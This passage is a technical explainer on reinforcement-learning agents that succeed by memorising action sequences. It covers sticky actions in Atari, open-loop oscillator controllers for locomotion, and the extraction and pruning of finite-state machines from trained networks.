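With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders. Sarsa(λ) lost nearly a fifth of its score in each of these games. DQN's largest loss was about 11%, in Asterix, and its score in Space Invaders rose slightly, from 673 to 687.

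However, each algorithm was trained from scratch in each condition, so the table compares algorithms and doesn't show how one frozen policy performs with and without sticky actions. A DQN network trained in the deterministic version might have lost much of its score if it had then been tested with sticky actions.

The Brute's collapse is also harder to explain than the failure of a replayed list. Under sticky actions the same button presses lead to different pictures, and the Brute stores different pictures under different nodes, so it can in principle respond to what happened. But random repeats make it very unlikely to reach the same long history twice, so it has almost no stored experience of the histories it does reach. Its 148 points in Space Invaders are therefore not the best open-loop score under sticky actions, and a list chosen to tolerate small delays might well do better.

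Hausknecht and Stone had earlier run the experiment with frozen policies. They took two agents from previous work, both trained by simulated evolution. One had evolved on the deterministic games, and they knew it memorised sequences. The other had evolved with 0.5% of its actions replaced by random ones, and it scored lower but tolerated randomness better. They tested both on 61 games under several kinds of randomness. Randomly repeating actions hurt the memorising agent badly and had very little effect on the other. This is a short workshop paper with one agent of each kind, but its results support a claim that the table can't support, that a policy that memorised a deterministic game does badly when the game stops being deterministic.

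Sticky actions don't lower the score of every open-loop policy. Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote that sticky actions have no effect on a policy that always chooses the same action, such as moving right along the corridor. A fixed list of actions also keeps most of its score wherever timing hardly matters, so a designer who uses sticky actions still needs to know roughly what a blind agent can score.

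### Other ways to add randomness

The most common alternative is to start each episode with a random number of idle moves, which leaves the rest of the game deterministic. With up to $k$ idle moves, the game can begin in at most $k+1$ ways, and an algorithm like the Brute can build a separate tree for each.

Hausknecht and Stone's results are compatible with this, even though idle moves changed their memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it was zero anyway. They added between 0 and 499 idle moves only after the agent had finished learning, so it had no chance to memorise a response to each start. The idle moves also considerably hurt the performance of the agent that had evolved with random actions, so for a frozen policy they can be too harsh a test as well as too weak a safeguard.

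Starting from random points in a human player's game lets researchers test an agent in very different situations, but it has the same basic weakness. It also makes scores hard to compare, because a player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong but not when starting near the end of one. Because the agent still controls its timing perfectly after the start, it can exploit bugs that depend on an exactly timed sequence of moves, as in Q\*bert.

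Other methods add randomness throughout the episode but have side effects. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones can make a careful player in Q\*bert jump off the pyramid and lose a life. Random delays have a similar problem, because the old action continues until the delay is over even if the agent has chosen a new one. With sticky actions, the agent can stop pressing the button before it reaches the edge, and the change will probably take effect in time. OpenAI's Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, instead made each action last a random number of frames. Each new action takes effect at once, but the agent can't react to anything that happens during it.

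Hausknecht and Stone suggested that two-player games were perhaps the best long-term remedy, since the other player would be unpredictable. But if the opponent were a deterministic program, it would respond to the same moves in the same way every time, so a memorised game would work again.

### What current Atari work uses

The recommendation to use sticky actions has been only partly adopted. The Atari software has switched them on by default since version 0.5.0, but the ready-made versions in Gymnasium have their own settings. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the current documentation page for these games, the maintainers cut the number of registered versions from 960 to 210 and kept two for each game. The v5 version follows Machado and colleagues and has a 25% chance of repeating an action. The other, NoFrameskip-v4, has no sticky actions, and the maintainers kept it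 because it was the most popular.

The same page has a warning that agents can reach state-of-the-art scores in the deterministic games by memorising actions and ignoring what they observe. The software's maintainers therefore know about the problem and have a remedy, but they still provide the deterministic version, presumably because researchers want to compare their results with older ones. EnvPool's *Atari*, the documentation for a library that runs many copies of a game at once, also still lists random idle moves among the standard options.

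An Atari score published today could therefore come from either version, and readers must check the settings to know which. The maintainers caution that sticky actions can lower an agent's score, so comparing a v4 score with a v5 score can make the agent tested in the easier setting look better than it is.

### Walking without sensors

The Brute looks like a cheat because nobody would want to use its list of button presses outside the emulator. It is harder to call a robot a cheat if it walks well without using its observations.

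Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, built such a controller for five standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In each task, a simulated body with several joints has to move forward, and the reward depends mostly on how fast it goes. The controller gives every joint $i$ a desired position that swings back and forth in a wave:

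$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i$$

The amplitude $a_i$ sets how far the joint swings, the offset $b_i$ is the middle of the swing, and the phase shift $\varphi_i$ determines whether the joint moves ahead of or behind the others. The angle $\theta_i$ advances at speed $\omega_{\text{swing}}$ while the sine in this equation is positive and at $\omega_{\text{stance}}$ otherwise.

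The names refer to the parts of a step in which a leg swings through the air or stands on the ground. But the controller switches speed based only on where it is in its own cycle, without detecting contact with the ground. Neither the equation nor the speed rule uses a sensor reading, so one could compute every desired position before the robot moves.

An optimisation method called CMA-ES sets the controllers' parameters. It tests a population of 30 settings and uses the total reward each one earns to propose new ones. For Hopper, a one-legged body with three joints, it searches over three amplitudes, two phase shifts and the two speeds. The controllers had about a dozen parameters on average. Linear policies trained with Augmented Random Search (ARS), a simple method, had 7 times as many. Neural networks trained with two widely used algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Soft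 Actor-Critic (SAC), had 800 and 27,000 times as many, respectively.

The controller for Swimmer, a chain-like body with two joints, is even simpler. Both joints follow a sine wave at 0.62 cycles per second, with a small difference in timing between them. Without that difference, the score drops from 356 to below zero.

One part of the system does use sensors. The simulator expects torques, so a standard motor controller compares each joint's desired position with its actual position and speed, and pushes accordingly:

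$$\text{torque}_i = k_p\,(q_i^{\text{des}} - q_i) - k_d\,\dot{q}_i$$

Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with one. That is reasonable, but it makes the walker open-loop only above the level of the motors. If a leg meets resistance, the motor controller pushes harder without any instruction from the oscillators. The torques also looked periodic, and Raffin and colleagues think more oscillators could replace the motor controller, but they left this for later work.

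The comparison covered four learning algorithms: SAC, PPO, ARS and Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), an older neural-network method. Each was trained for one million steps, with ten repetitions. One version of the oscillators also had one million steps, and a second version had three million.

| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | ARS | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
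| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

(PPO's results for Hopper and Walker are identical down to the margin of error, so one of them may be a copying mistake.)

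With equal budgets, the oscillators beat PPO on three of the five tasks and beat every algorithm on Swimmer. SAC scored far higher than the oscillators on the other four tasks. On Ant, for example, the oscillators got 27% of SAC's score.

If the motor controller counts as part of the environment, each oscillator score is a lower bound on the best open-loop score for that task. PPO's 796 points on Ant are then no evidence that PPO used its observations, since a controller that ignores observations gets 1,235. SAC's much higher scores suggest that feedback helps, but they don't prove it, because the best fixed sequence may be much better than any in the table. The oscillators can produce only one family of wave-like movements, and their score on Ant rose by more than 70% when the search had more time.

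### A sensor that did more harm than good

Raffin and colleagues then corrupted one of the trained agents' sensors by adding random noise, making it read zero, or making it stick at a large constant value. SAC's performance fell quickly under these faults. PPO and ARS declined the least of the learning algorithms. The oscillators were unaffected because they don't read the sensor.

The researchers trained a second SAC agent with noise on the same sensor throughout training. This agent learned to ignore the reading and coped much better with the faults. The researchers conclude that the sensor is not essential for good results on these tasks, and that the ordinary SAC agent was sensitive to an input it did not need.

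This is a real case like that of the driver who can't leave the driveway without his thermometer. The drop in SAC's score shows that the network had come to depend on the sensor's normal values, but not that the sensor's information was useful.

### From simulation to a real robot

The last test used a cat-sized robot with four legs and eight joints, each with a spring between the motor and the limb. The researchers trained both SAC and the oscillators in simulation to move the robot forward as fast as possible for five seconds. They then ran the trained controllers on the real robot for ten episodes.

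In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the oscillators reached 0.55. On the real robot, SAC reached only 0.04, while the oscillators reached 0.36, the fastest walk on record for that machine. SAC had learned to send rapidly changing commands that worked in the simulator, which did not model the motors, but made the real robot jerk and could have damaged it.

The result is better evidence for using oscillators than for ignoring observations. Oscillators produce smooth movements whatever their parameters are, which SAC did not. A controller that used its sensors and also moved smoothly might have done better than either. Raffin and colleagues also left out the usual aids for moving a policy from simulation to reality, such as varying the simulated physics during training or adding terms to the reward, to see how each method would do without them. The experiment therefore doesn't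 show that SAC would lose if it had those aids.

### When ignoring observations is a good solution

Still, the quadruped is a strong reason not to treat every blind controller as a failure. Its task was to walk forward quickly, and the controller achieved this on real hardware with fewer than 25 adjustable parameters and no risk from faulty sensors above the motor level. Some researchers now look for such solutions deliberately. *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach, 2025) presents three algorithms that learn a fixed sequence of actions, and reports that they clearly outperform existing baselines on swinging up a pendulum and on two MuJoCo tasks.

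An open-loop controller is a reasonable choice if the same movements work every time and small errors don't build up. In walking, springs and motor controllers can absorb minor disturbances, but in a memorised game of Space Invaders small errors usually build up. It also helps if failures do little harm and the goal stays fixed during the episode, since a blind controller can't take a new instruction. Raffin and colleagues acknowledge that an open-loop controller can't, by design, recover from a fall, and their oscillators scored lower when they pushed the simulated robots in random directions about 50 times per episode.

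Whether such a controller counts as a hollow solution depends on the purpose of the check. If a company wants a machine that walks quickly across a level floor, a speed test on a level floor measures the right thing, and the oscillators are a valid solution. They are a hollow solution if the company uses the same test to find out whether the machine can keep its balance when people bump into it.

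Anyone who reads the oscillator equations can see that the controller has no sensor input and can decide where to use it. Users of a neural network that receives sensor readings but ignores them have no such warning, and they may use it where it has to react.

For most walking robots, Raffin and colleagues favour combining oscillators, which provide the basic rhythm, with a learned policy that adjusts it using the sensors. Such a robot could pass a walking test even if the learned policy contributed nothing. To find out whether the policy helps, its builders would have to run the oscillators alone on the same test and compare the scores, preferably while someone pushes the robot.

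## Turning a trained network into a readable state machine

The equations of a recurrent network don't show whether it uses its observations, because that depends on thousands of learned weights. To get around this, Koul and colleagues converted trained networks into Moore machines, some small enough to draw on one page.

A Moore machine is a finite-state machine in which each state has an output, here the agent's action. It also has a starting state, a finite list of observation symbols, and a table that gives the next state for each pair of state and symbol. At each step, the agent takes the action assigned to its current state, receives a symbol, and looks up the next state in the table.

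### Working a small machine by hand

Suppose a bowling agent has three states, and the screen can produce two symbols, p and q.

| State | Action | Next state after p | Next state after q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | Roll | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Roll | 1 | 1 |

The agent's memory depends on the screen, since state 1 leads to state 2 after p and to state 3 after q. But states 2 and 3 have the same action and the same next states, so the agent's later actions don't depend on which of them it was in, and we can merge them. State 1 then leads to the merged state after either symbol, and the merged state always leads back to state 1. The two columns are now identical, so p and q also merge, which leaves two states and one symbol.

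With one symbol, the next state depends only on the current state, so we can write $h_{t+1} = g(h_t)$. Applying this rule $t$ times from the starting state gives

$$a_t = \pi\big(g^t(h_0)\big)$$

The right-hand side contains only the starting state and the time step, with nothing from the screen, so the policy is open-loop. Because a one-symbol machine has finitely many states, it must return to an earlier state if it runs for long enough, and it then repeats the same actions. Every such run therefore consists of an opening sequence, possibly empty, followed by a loop.

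If we change the action of state 3 to "Wait", states 2 and 3 can't merge. The symbols then have different consequences, and the agent's actions depend on the screen. In general, if the table is complete and several symbols remain after all possible merging, at least some of the differences between them affect the agent's actions, though not necessarily its score.

### Quantised bottleneck insertion

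The conversion starts from an ordinary trained network. The Atari network had four layers that reduced the image to features, followed by the recurrent layer with its 32 numbers. The researchers trained it with A3C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, then let it play and recorded its features and hidden state at every step. To vary the recordings, they let it play normally for a random number of steps and then took a random action 30% of the time.

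Hidden states are lists of real numbers and hardly ever repeat exactly, so they can't serve directly as the rows of a table. To turn them into symbols, Koul and colleagues trained two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the hidden states. An autoencoder passes its input through a middle layer and then tries to rebuild the input from what that layer contains. In these autoencoders, each unit of the middle layer can take only the values −1, 0 and 1. If $E$ is the part before the middle layer and $D$ the part after it, the output is

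$$b(x) = D\big(\text{quantize}(E(x))\big)$$

where "quantize" rounds each number to one of the three values.

The usual activation function for numbers between −1 and 1 is tanh, but it is steep around zero, so a network rarely learns to produce a 0. The researchers used a function that is flat there:

$$\phi(x) = 1.5\tanh(x) + 0.5\tanh(-3x)$$

An input of 0.6, for example, gives 0.54 under tanh, which rounds to 1, but 0.33 under $\phi$, which rounds to 0. Rounding also causes a problem for training, because training follows slopes and a rounded number doesn't change when its input changes slightly. The standard solution, a straight-through estimator, rounds as usual but calculates the slopes as if no rounding had happened.

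The researchers then inserted both autoencoders into the network, one between the image features and the recurrent layer, and the other on the loop that carries the hidden state from one time step to the next. Because the autoencoders don't rebuild their inputs perfectly, inserting them sometimes lowered the score. When that happened, the researchers fine-tuned the combined network on the original recordings. They trained it to match the original network's probabilities for all the actions, which proved more stable than training it to copy only the chosen action.

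Information now passes from the screen to the memory, and from one memory to the next, only through the three-valued codes. The researchers ran the combined network again and listed every transition as an old memory code, an observation code, a new memory code and an action. Each distinct memory code becomes a state, and each distinct observation code becomes a symbol. A middle layer with 64 units allows about $3.4 \times 10^{30}$ codes, but fewer than 400 memory codes appeared in Pong.

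The last step is minimisation, which merges states and symbols as in the hand example. The researchers merged the states with an algorithm that Paull and Unger published in 1959.

Koul and colleagues also tried building a network with three-valued memory and training it directly, but they couldn't get high scores on Atari games. Converting a trained network also has an advantage over earlier methods, which built a state machine separately from the network and could offer it only as a stand-in. Here the codes are part of a network that can play the game, so its score can be used to check how much damage the conversion did.

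### Tests with known answers

Before turning to Atari, Koul and colleagues tested the method on problems whose correct machine they knew. In each, the environment is in one of four hidden modes, and each mode has one correct action. The agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of the episode if it chose correctly at every step. It observes only a number between 0 and 1. At some steps this number falls in the quarter of the range that belongs to the current mode, and at the others it is random noise.

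In Amnesia, the mode changes at random after every step and the number always indicates it, so the agent needs no memory. In Blind, the modes follow a fixed sequence and the number is always noise, so the agent has to count. In Tracker, a mode can last several steps but the number indicates it only on the first one, so the agent has to read the number at the right moments and count in between.

The researchers trained a small recurrent network for each environment to imitate the best policy, then converted each network into a state machine using four combinations of bottleneck sizes. In 11 of the 12 cases, they recovered the correct minimal machine, which has four states and four symbols for Amnesia, ten states and one symbol for Blind, and ten states and four symbols for Tracker. The exception was Tracker with the smallest bottlenecks, where the machine had 50 states and scored 98%. Using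 either autoencoder alone left the score perfect, so the lower score came from their combined errors.

The Blind result matters most for detecting agents that ignore their input. Before minimisation, the Blind machines had six to eight observation symbols, because the autoencoder gave different noise values different codes. Minimisation merged all the symbols into one because none of the differences between them affected an action.

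A second set of tests used seven simple rules for accepting or rejecting strings of zeros and ones. The method found the known minimal machine for six of them, though for one of those it needed the larger of two bottlenecks. The seventh rule accepts a string if the numbers of ones and zeros differ by a multiple of three. A machine needs only three states to do this, but the extracted machines had 11 or 12. The network was only 99% accurate on this rule, so a machine that followed the rule perfectly would not have described the network correctly.

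In both sets of tests, the machine had too many states only when its accuracy was below 100%. A lower score is therefore a useful warning sign, but an unchanged score is less reassuring, as Bowling shows.

### What the Atari machines looked like

Koul and colleagues converted one trained network for each of six games, again with four combinations of bottleneck sizes. The ranges below cover the four results for each game.

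| Game | DQN | Original network | After conversion | States | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 18.9 | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 30.3 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 42.4 | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 71.8 | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 401.2 | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

All four Bowling machines have a single observation symbol, so each plays an opening sequence of actions and then repeats a loop. The researchers remark that this is not obvious from watching the network play.

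The single symbol was there before minimisation, because the observation autoencoder gave every recorded frame the same code. The recurrent layer therefore received the same input at every step, whatever was on the screen, and the network still scored 60 without any fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues had in effect disconnected the screen without lowering the score, which is direct evidence that the network did not usefully depend on what the screen showed.

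The evidence that the original network's actions never changed with the picture is slightly weaker, because rounding could have erased small differences between frames that affected a few button presses. The sizes of the machines are another reason for some caution. The smaller memory bottleneck gave 33 states and the larger one gave 24. Only one minimal one-symbol machine can produce a given endless sequence of actions, so these two must press different buttons at some point, even though both score 60. At most one of them copies the original network exactly.

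Not every network that scores 60 in Bowling ignores the screen in this way. Danesh and colleagues later extracted minimal Bowling machines with the same score that had 12 and 19 symbols. One of them used the same bottleneck sizes as a 2018 machine with one symbol, so the sizes can't explain the difference. It may instead come from training a new network or new autoencoders. Koul and colleagues' finding therefore applies to one trained network, and anyone who trains another has to check again.

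### Freeway and the choice of pass mark

The Freeway machine has one state, one symbol and one action, Up, which it repeats until the game ends. The chicken walks into the traffic, gets knocked back, walks on and crosses the road 21 times. Koul and colleagues acknowledge that a list of the network's actions would have shown that it always chooses Up, without extracting a machine.

A score of 21 points looks like a success next to the published A3C score for Freeway, which was 0.1, but not next to the DQN score of 30.3. The policy that always presses Up would have failed a check that required DQN's score.

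Published results already gave reason to distrust a score of 21. In 2012, *The Arcade Learning Environment* reported that the best policy of repeating a single action scored 21.0 in Freeway. A variant that occasionally replaced the repeated action with a random one scored 22.5, so the best open-loop policy in that setup scores at least 22.5, more than always pressing Up.

The same baseline would have been misleading in Bowling. The best constant action scored 30.0, but the one-symbol machines, which also play blind, score 60. Someone who took 30 as the limit of blind play would have wrongly concluded that any agent scoring 42 must be responding to the pins.

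Machado and colleagues measured 1.1 points for the Brute in Freeway, a twentieth of what holding Up earns, so the Brute's score is a much looser lower bound on the best open-loop score. The Brute chose among 18 actions and was still learning, while the network of Koul and colleagues chose among three and had finished training. The Brute also held each action for five frames and the network for four, but that difference doesn't explain the gap, because the constant action in the 2012 baseline also lasted five frames.

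### The first reading of Pong

The Pong network won 21 to 0, and one of its machines has three states and ten symbols. Each state corresponds to one of the three available actions. Each symbol leads to the same state regardless of the machine's previous state, so the agent's next action depends only on the current observation. Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy is reactive and needs no memory, like the best policy in Amnesia.

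This is the opposite of the Bowling result, and it fits a simple strategy for Pong: a player can do quite well by moving the paddle towards the height of the ball, which is visible in a single frame. But a memoryless policy can also win by reproducing a memorised game. In a deterministic game each frame appears at fixed moments, so a network can tell from the frame how far the game has progressed and choose the memorised action.

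The extracted table can't easily separate the two because most of its cells are empty. Before minimisation, the three-state machine had 373 states and 372 symbols, which makes 138,756 combinations. If the network plays the same game every time, even a game of 10,000 steps fills at most 7% of the cells. The minimisation algorithm is designed for tables with blanks and may treat a blank as whatever value lets states merge.

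How the blanks in the table are filled can determine whether the policy is open-loop or reactive. Suppose the recordings contain only two transitions, from state 1 to state 2 after symbol p, and from state 2 to state 1 after symbol q, with the actions alternating between Move and Roll. The entries for q in state 1 and p in state 2 are then blank. If they are filled so that both symbols lead from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 1, the symbols merge and the policy is open-loop. If they are filled so that p always leads to state 2 and q always leads to state 1, the policy is purely reactive. Both tables agree with the recordings. The Pong machine has the second form.

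Bowling and Freeway don't have this problem, because a machine with a single symbol has no other column to leave blank. Danesh and colleagues also object that minimisation puts frames that look quite different to a person into the same state, so nobody can say what the state stands for. They went back to the larger machines, removed branches one at a time, and arrived at a different interpretation of Pong.

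### Situations missing from the recordings

In Breakout, the network's score fell from 773 to around 400 after conversion, even with fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues traced the loss to one rare moment. After clearing the first wall of bricks, the player has to press the fire button to continue. The original network did this, but the converted one did not, and the game timed out. The autoencoders had reconstructed that part of the game badly, presumably because the recordings contained so little of it.

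The Space Invaders machines also scored between a fifth and two fifths lower than the original network, which the researchers again attributed to poor reconstruction of rare situations. The loss doesn't seem to be inherent in the method, since Danesh and colleagues later reported Space Invaders machines that scored 1,820, the same as the 2018 network. However, inferring anything about the original network from the lower-scoring machines is risky, because they don't reproduce what it did in the missing situations, which may be exactly when it used the screen.

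A machine can also match the score perfectly and still cover only what happened in the recordings. If somebody moved the ball during a Pong rally, the new picture might produce a code that isn't in the table. Likewise, the Bowling machine has a single symbol because every frame in those runs got the same code, but a very different picture might get another.

### Newer ways to extract machines and programs

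*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1967 result by Gold that observed runs alone, however many, are not enough to identify the machine that generated them. Cho and colleagues build state machines from the records of language-model agents. They reduce each message to a label, such as the name of the software tool it calls, and merge all the points in the records that follow the same label. The resulting machines have between 7 and 43 states on twelve public datasets.

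These machines are useful for predicting an agent's next step or spotting a run that is about to fail, but they are little help in judging whether the agent's actions depend on what it observes, because replacing a tool's answer with its label discards the content that a responsive agent would have to read. In one customer-service benchmark, a single machine built from the records of four language models fitted each model's records perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the sequence of steps more than the model does.

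Instead of collecting more recordings, an algorithm can query the missing cases directly. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) applies this idea to robot behaviour and illustrates it on a four-by-four grid called FrozenLake. The algorithm starts with a single state and queries what follows from histories it has not yet covered. If its current machine gets a history wrong, that history is a counterexample, and the algorithm adds states until the machine accounts for it. In the grid example, this uncovers a state where two routes divide and a later one where they meet again.

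In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study planning problems in which the agent sees only part of the state. They point out that in the 2018 bottleneck, the number of possible memory codes grows exponentially with the number of units, the memory can't change at random, and the straight-through trick gives biased gradients. They replace the bottleneck with a second network that imitates the first, with a preset number of memory states. To read off the controller, they feed this second network every combination of memory state and observation, so the table has no missing entries. A controller that ignored its observations would have the same entry for every observation in a given memory state.

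On seven test problems, these controllers had three memory states on average. The counts aren't comparable with those for Atari, because here the action depends on the current observation as well as the memory state. The controllers scored slightly below the original networks. In a drone problem with 520,000 environment states, the value fell from 0.61 to 0.58. Since the researchers have a complete model of each problem, they can calculate the controller's value exactly instead of estimating it from trial runs. But the entries for combinations that never occurred in the recordings are the second network's predictions, and the original network might have acted differently.

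*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts small controllers from trained recurrent ones, partly by grouping hidden states that lie close together, and proves that the extracted controllers are equivalent to known machines. It states that these proofs carry over to the neural controllers only under additional conditions.

Other researchers turn policies into programs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes INTERPRETER, a method that trains a decision tree to imitate a network, then rewrites the tree as Python code with if-else statements. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) also trains simpler policies by imitation, then translates them into a common language to compare how easily a person could follow them.

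A program's code can be searched for uses of the observations, but the result may not hold for the network the program imitates. A decision tree that receives only the current observation cannot count time steps, so it could reproduce the Bowling network's memorised sequence only by using details of the picture to work out how far the game had progressed. Its code would contain many conditions about the screen, even though the network itself does not need the screen.

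## Removing the branches that depend on observations

Koul and colleagues' minimised Pong machine had three states, and its next action seemed to depend only on the current picture. Danesh and colleagues trained a new Pong network, left its state machine unminimised and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Their network plays a memorised routine and uses the picture only to choose between versions of the routine that win equally well.

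Researchers removed the branches that depend on observations one at a time and checked the score to see whether each one mattered. In all seven Atari games they studied, the machine did not need any of these branches.

### How minimisation can create decisions

A decision point is a state of the machine from which different observations lead to different next states. Minimisation reduces the number of states, but it can increase the number of decision points. Suppose a recording contains one run, in which the agent moves left, right, left and then up. Picture a takes it from state 1 to state 2, b from 2 to 3, and c from 3 to 4.

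| State | Action | Next state after a | Next state after b | Next state after c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | 2 | – | – |
| 2 | Right | – | 3 | – |
| 3 | Left | – | – | 4 |
| 4 | Up | – | – | – |

No state has more than one recorded successor, so the machine has no decision points. But states 1 and 3 have the same action, and their entries never conflict because each has a blank where the other has a number. The minimisation algorithm can therefore merge them. The merged state leads to state 2 after picture a and to state 4 after picture c, so it is a decision point. The original machine used its memory to distinguish its two moves to the left, while the merged machine has to use the picture.

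The same thing happened on a larger scale in the trained networks. One Boxing machine had 1,320 states and no decision points, and minimising it left 15 states, all of them decision points. In Ms. Pac-Man, a single minimised state covered an early frame, a frame with a ghost about to catch the player, and a late frame with few pellets left. Danesh and colleagues saw no way to test the branches of such a state separately.

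### Comparing the pictures at a decision point

The researchers therefore kept the full machine and simplified only the drawing of it. For example, they omitted the opening and closing phases of each game, which left 19 of the 34 decision points in Ms. Pac-Man. The drawing keeps the remaining decision points and the routes between them. In Bowling, only 5 of the 630 states were decision points.

They next wanted to know what distinguishes the pictures that lead down different branches. For this they adapted integrated gradients, an existing method that changes one picture gradually into another and adds up how much each pixel's change affects a chosen number in the network. Here the number, $f$, is one of those that the observation autoencoder computes just before rounding. For two pictures $o_1$ and $o_2$ from different branches, each pixel $i$ gets a value $S_i$ such that

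$$\sum_i S_i[f](o_1, o_2) = f(o_1) - f(o_2)$$

If $f$ is 0.7 for the first picture, which rounds to 1, and 0.2 for the second, which rounds to 0, the pixels' contributions add up to the difference, 0.5. The pixels around the ball might contribute 0.4 and those around a paddle the remaining 0.1. Pixels that are identical in both pictures contribute nothing.

This differential attention map shows why two pictures received different codes, but not whether the difference matters in the game. The maps often marked tiny differences between almost identical frames, and the play that followed different branches often looked similar. Danesh and colleagues began to suspect that many decision points were harmless accidents of training.

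### Functional pruning

They tested this suspicion with a procedure called functional pruning:

1. Run the machine several times and count how often it takes each branch.
2. At a decision point, remove the least used branch. Whenever the machine would have taken it, send the machine down the most used branch instead.
3. Run the altered machine and measure its score.
4. If the score has fallen by more than a set tolerance, put the branch back. Otherwise leave it out permanently.
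5. Repeat with the next least used branch, and then at the other decision points.

If no decision points remain, the machine's actions depend only on the time step. Danesh and colleagues then call the original policy a pruned open-loop policy, even though its actions depended on the screen before pruning. The driver with the thermometer has such a policy.

Unlike blanking the screen, pruning replaces each choice with an option that the agent already uses.

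The procedure is greedy, meaning that it settles each branch before going on to the next. A branch that it keeps early on might have become removable later, so the number of remaining decision points can overstate how many the agent needs. (The pseudocode in the appendix differs from the description in the text. It tests one branch per decision point and removes the harmless ones together at the end, which could go wrong if two branches can each be spared only while the other is there. Since the researchers report the score of the finished machine, such an error would show up as a lower score.)

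Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, apply the same idea to decision trees that imitate trained networks. Their algorithm removes the least visited parts of a tree in batches and reruns the policy. If the reward falls too far, it tries each half of the batch separately. When it can remove nothing more, it retries the parts it failed to remove earlier, which partly solves the problem of removal order.

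They also deal with a weakness of any rule that tolerates small losses, which is that the losses can add up. Let $R_{i-1}$ be the reward before the current cut, $\Delta$ the largest loss allowed in one step, $\Phi$ an absolute minimum, and $\Gamma$ the original reward minus $\Delta$. The tree after the cut must earn at least

$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

For example, suppose the original tree earns 200, $\Delta$ is 10 and $\Phi$ is 160. If earlier cuts have lowered the reward to 180, the next step may lower it to 170, but no sequence of cuts can take it below 160. If a cut happens to raise the reward to 230, the next tree still needs to earn only 190.

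In a deterministic game, one run gives the exact score, but the test can be noisy when episodes vary. In their results for a version of Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a small spacecraft, the tree earned 237 points with 1,024 end nodes, 137 with 121 and 206 with 32. The standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 160, so a harmless cut could easily look harmful, or a harmful one harmless.

### Choosing between three loops in Pong

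The Pong network of Danesh and colleagues scored the maximum of 21. It won each point with a "kill shot" that the built-in opponent couldn't return, although its movements were not exactly the same every time. Its full machine had only one decision point, which it passed through once per round before entering one of three loops. Each loop won the point and led back to the decision point.

The frames that led into two of these loops looked almost identical. The attention map highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball's starting position differed very slightly between even and odd rounds, and the network used this difference to select a loop.

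After functional pruning removed every branch except one, the machine still won 21 to 0 by repeating a single loop. Someone who saw only the map might have concluded that the network tracks the ball to select its hits.

This changes the earlier interpretation of Pong as purely reactive play. When Danesh and colleagues minimised their own Pong machine, the result was a tangled machine that linked unrelated states and showed no sign of the single decision point. Minimising a machine can therefore change whether it looks like a player that reacts to every frame or one that repeats a routine.

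### Seven games without a necessary choice

The researchers got the same result in deterministic versions of Boxing, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Pruning removed all 102 decision points from the Space Invaders machine, which still scored 1,820. The Boxing machine had none even before pruning. In Ms. Pac-Man, the score rose by 20 points after pruning.

The researchers then repeated the analysis on networks trained with R2D2, a more recent algorithm for recurrent networks. Each table cell gives the results for the smaller and the larger pair of bottlenecks.

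| Game (R2D2) | Decision points, full machine | After pruning | After minimisation instead | Score before and after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 4 | 19 / 18 |
| Boxing | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 15 | 100 / 100 |
| Breakout | 2 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 19 | 758 / 763 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 21 / 25 | 0 / 0 | 27 / 19 | 10,000 / 10,000 |
| Pong | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 4 | 21 / 21 |
| Seaquest | 28 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 23 / 21 | 381,000 / 390,000 |
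| Space Invaders | 63 / 42 | 0 / 0 | 28 / 9 | 51,000 / 52,000 |

Koul and colleagues had judged from the links in their minimised machines that the agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Boxing used both memory and observations. The table suggests that this result was partly an effect of minimisation, which gave the Boxing machine 15 decision points when the full machine had none. The comparison isn't exact, because the later networks were new and had a slightly larger final image layer.

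The number of decision points also depends on how coarsely the autoencoders round. The same Space Invaders network has 63 with one pair of bottlenecks and 42 with the other, so neither figure measures how much the network reacts to the screen. The result after pruning is more stable, since it was zero for both pairs in every game.

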